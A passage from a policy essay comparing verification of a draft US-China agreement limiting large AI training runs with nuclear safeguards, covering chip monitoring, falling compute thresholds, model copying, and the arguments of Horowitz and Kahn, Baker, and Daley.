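Outside intelligence would have a larger formal role than it does in nuclear safeguards. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the agreement's technical body learned. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards agreements do not. Nuclear informants have mostly had to flee first, as did the engineer who exposed Iraq's electromagnetic separation project.

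Chips need continuous monitoring much more than nuclear material does. A site with 100,000 H100s can reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so an overnight camera failure could hide a run that breaks it. The IAEA's strictest detection goal, by comparison, is a month. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the same site would need most of a year to reach it. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks nobody knows yet whether a country breaking an agreement would need months, hours or even just seconds to do anything dangerous.

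After a gap in monitoring, inspectors could recount the chips and compare the total with factory records, but they could not reconstruct what the chips had computed during the gap.

Physical traces would help inspectors much less with AI chips than they did in Iran, where uranium particles survived months of alterations at Kalaye Electric. An operator can erase a data center's disks quickly, and a chip does not normally carry a permanent record of its past work. At a large site, the building is evidence because nobody could remove 12,500 servers and their cooling plant in a day without attracting attention. But 16 H100s fit in two servers, which would fit in a van. Scher suggests that documents could partly replace particles as evidence, since researchers usually need to write down their ideas and results. International inspectors with search warrants could look for those records.

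The moving threshold is the hardest difference to deal with. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when the agreement began would need only 10²² a little over four years later. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can perform that many in a week.

For this reason, the draft would also ban research into better training methods, more efficient chips and ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. Nuclear safeguards have never depended on stopping research on this scale, and such a ban would be very hard to verify. Scher informally guesses that the ban would cut work on frontier methods to between 1% and 10% of the earlier level. Scher also expects AI systems to be doing much, perhaps all, of this research before any agreement takes effect. These systems are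 easy to copy and would be harder to detect than human researchers.

Advanced AI chips would be easier for inspectors to monitor at the source than uranium. Inspectors could watch the few factories that make the chips, whereas no agreement could station them at every uranium deposit in the world.

Under the draft, renting chips abroad would not let a customer avoid monitoring as long as the host country had joined, because inspectors would monitor the chips wherever they were. A company in one country can rent chips in a second country for a researcher in a third, which has no close parallel with plutonium. However, safeguards agreements already cover nuclear material that a state controls abroad.

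A trained model is harder to control than the chips. The IAEA could remove Iraq's reactor fuel and account for every fuel element, but a model is a file, and inspectors who deleted one copy could never be sure that it was the last. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors would therefore have to catch a run while it was under way. Between 50 and 100 models were already above the draft's threshold in mid-2025, and because anyone can download many of them, the draft restricts only their further training. Controlling the chips would still help after a leak, because running a large model for many users takes many chips.

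### The case that the nuclear model misleads

Some critics think the whole nuclear comparison is a mistake. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear system essentially an export cartel, which works because its members control enriched uranium and plutonium that nobody else can get without them. They think AI has no such input. Smugglers already move advanced chips into China, Chinese firms will probably catch up in making them, and anyone can copy an algorithm or a model. AI also has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb.

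Horowitz and Kahn add that even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If freely available models slightly behind the best are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, limits on the newest chips will achieve little. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

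Horowitz and Kahn seem to overstate the argument about inputs. Enriched uranium is scarce mainly because enrichment is difficult, and Pakistan and North Korea learned to do it outside the cartel. Advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason, and fewer places can make them than can enrich uranium. The claim that this concentration is temporary is stronger, but a temporary advantage could still last long enough to set up a register.

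Horowitz and Kahn's point that computing power adds value gradually partly weakens their case. If a little more computing power brings only a little more advantage, inspectors can miss small violations without much harm. They need near-perfect accuracy only if some level of AI would bring a sudden, very large advantage, as a first bomb does. In that case, the nuclear comparison fits better. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might have such an effect, though they regard the idea as unproven.

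The objection about freely available models is the strongest, but how much it matters depends on what an agreement is meant to do. Counting chips will not stop armies or criminals from using ordinary AI. It might still help governments limit or monitor the largest training runs, which is all that most of the proposals attempt.

### Baker's reply, and its conditions

Baker reviewed the nuclear record and concluded with "qualified optimism". The main obstacles to verifying rules on large-scale training would be secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent. For each, Baker finds a nuclear agreement that worked despite a difficulty at least as great. States let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under a 2010 treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that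 hid the warheads' design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centers would cost no more than what states accept for nuclear safeguards.

The claim covers training that uses thousands of specialized chips, so it gives little support to a rule that starts at 16 chips. It also holds only if engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and governments set up a first, incomplete system that they can expand quickly.

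Daley doubts that anyone can deal with the obstacles one at a time, because each makes the others worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, and the restrictions will leave doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in other countries will use those doubts to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. Better AI analysis adds to the problem, because even a series of brief reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how much spare capacity a country has. Daley also points out that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring, whereas some nuclear agreements relied on both sides accepting rough equality.

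Daley gives the example of the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure followed from the science, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. The AI draft's figure of 20 challenge inspections a year is similarly arbitrary, and negotiators could argue over it for just as long.

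Later history supports Baker a little more. By 1987 the same two governments had agreed to put inspectors at the gates of each other's missile plants, so the cycle that Daley describes can be broken. But that took 24 years, and the computation needed for a given AI capability could fall greatly in much less time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) concludes that near-term research and government policy changes could reduce the cost and the security concerns before any negotiation begins. Daley likewise wants joint technical tests to start early, in short rounds that researchers can revise as AI changes.

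The nuclear record gives good support to Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system that can grow. Inspectors could start taking swipe samples in declared plants under existing agreements, while the Additional Protocol needed each country's consent, and some countries still refuse it. The AI draft would avoid some of the delay of seeking consent by letting the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately, but after 30 days either the United States or China could veto the change.
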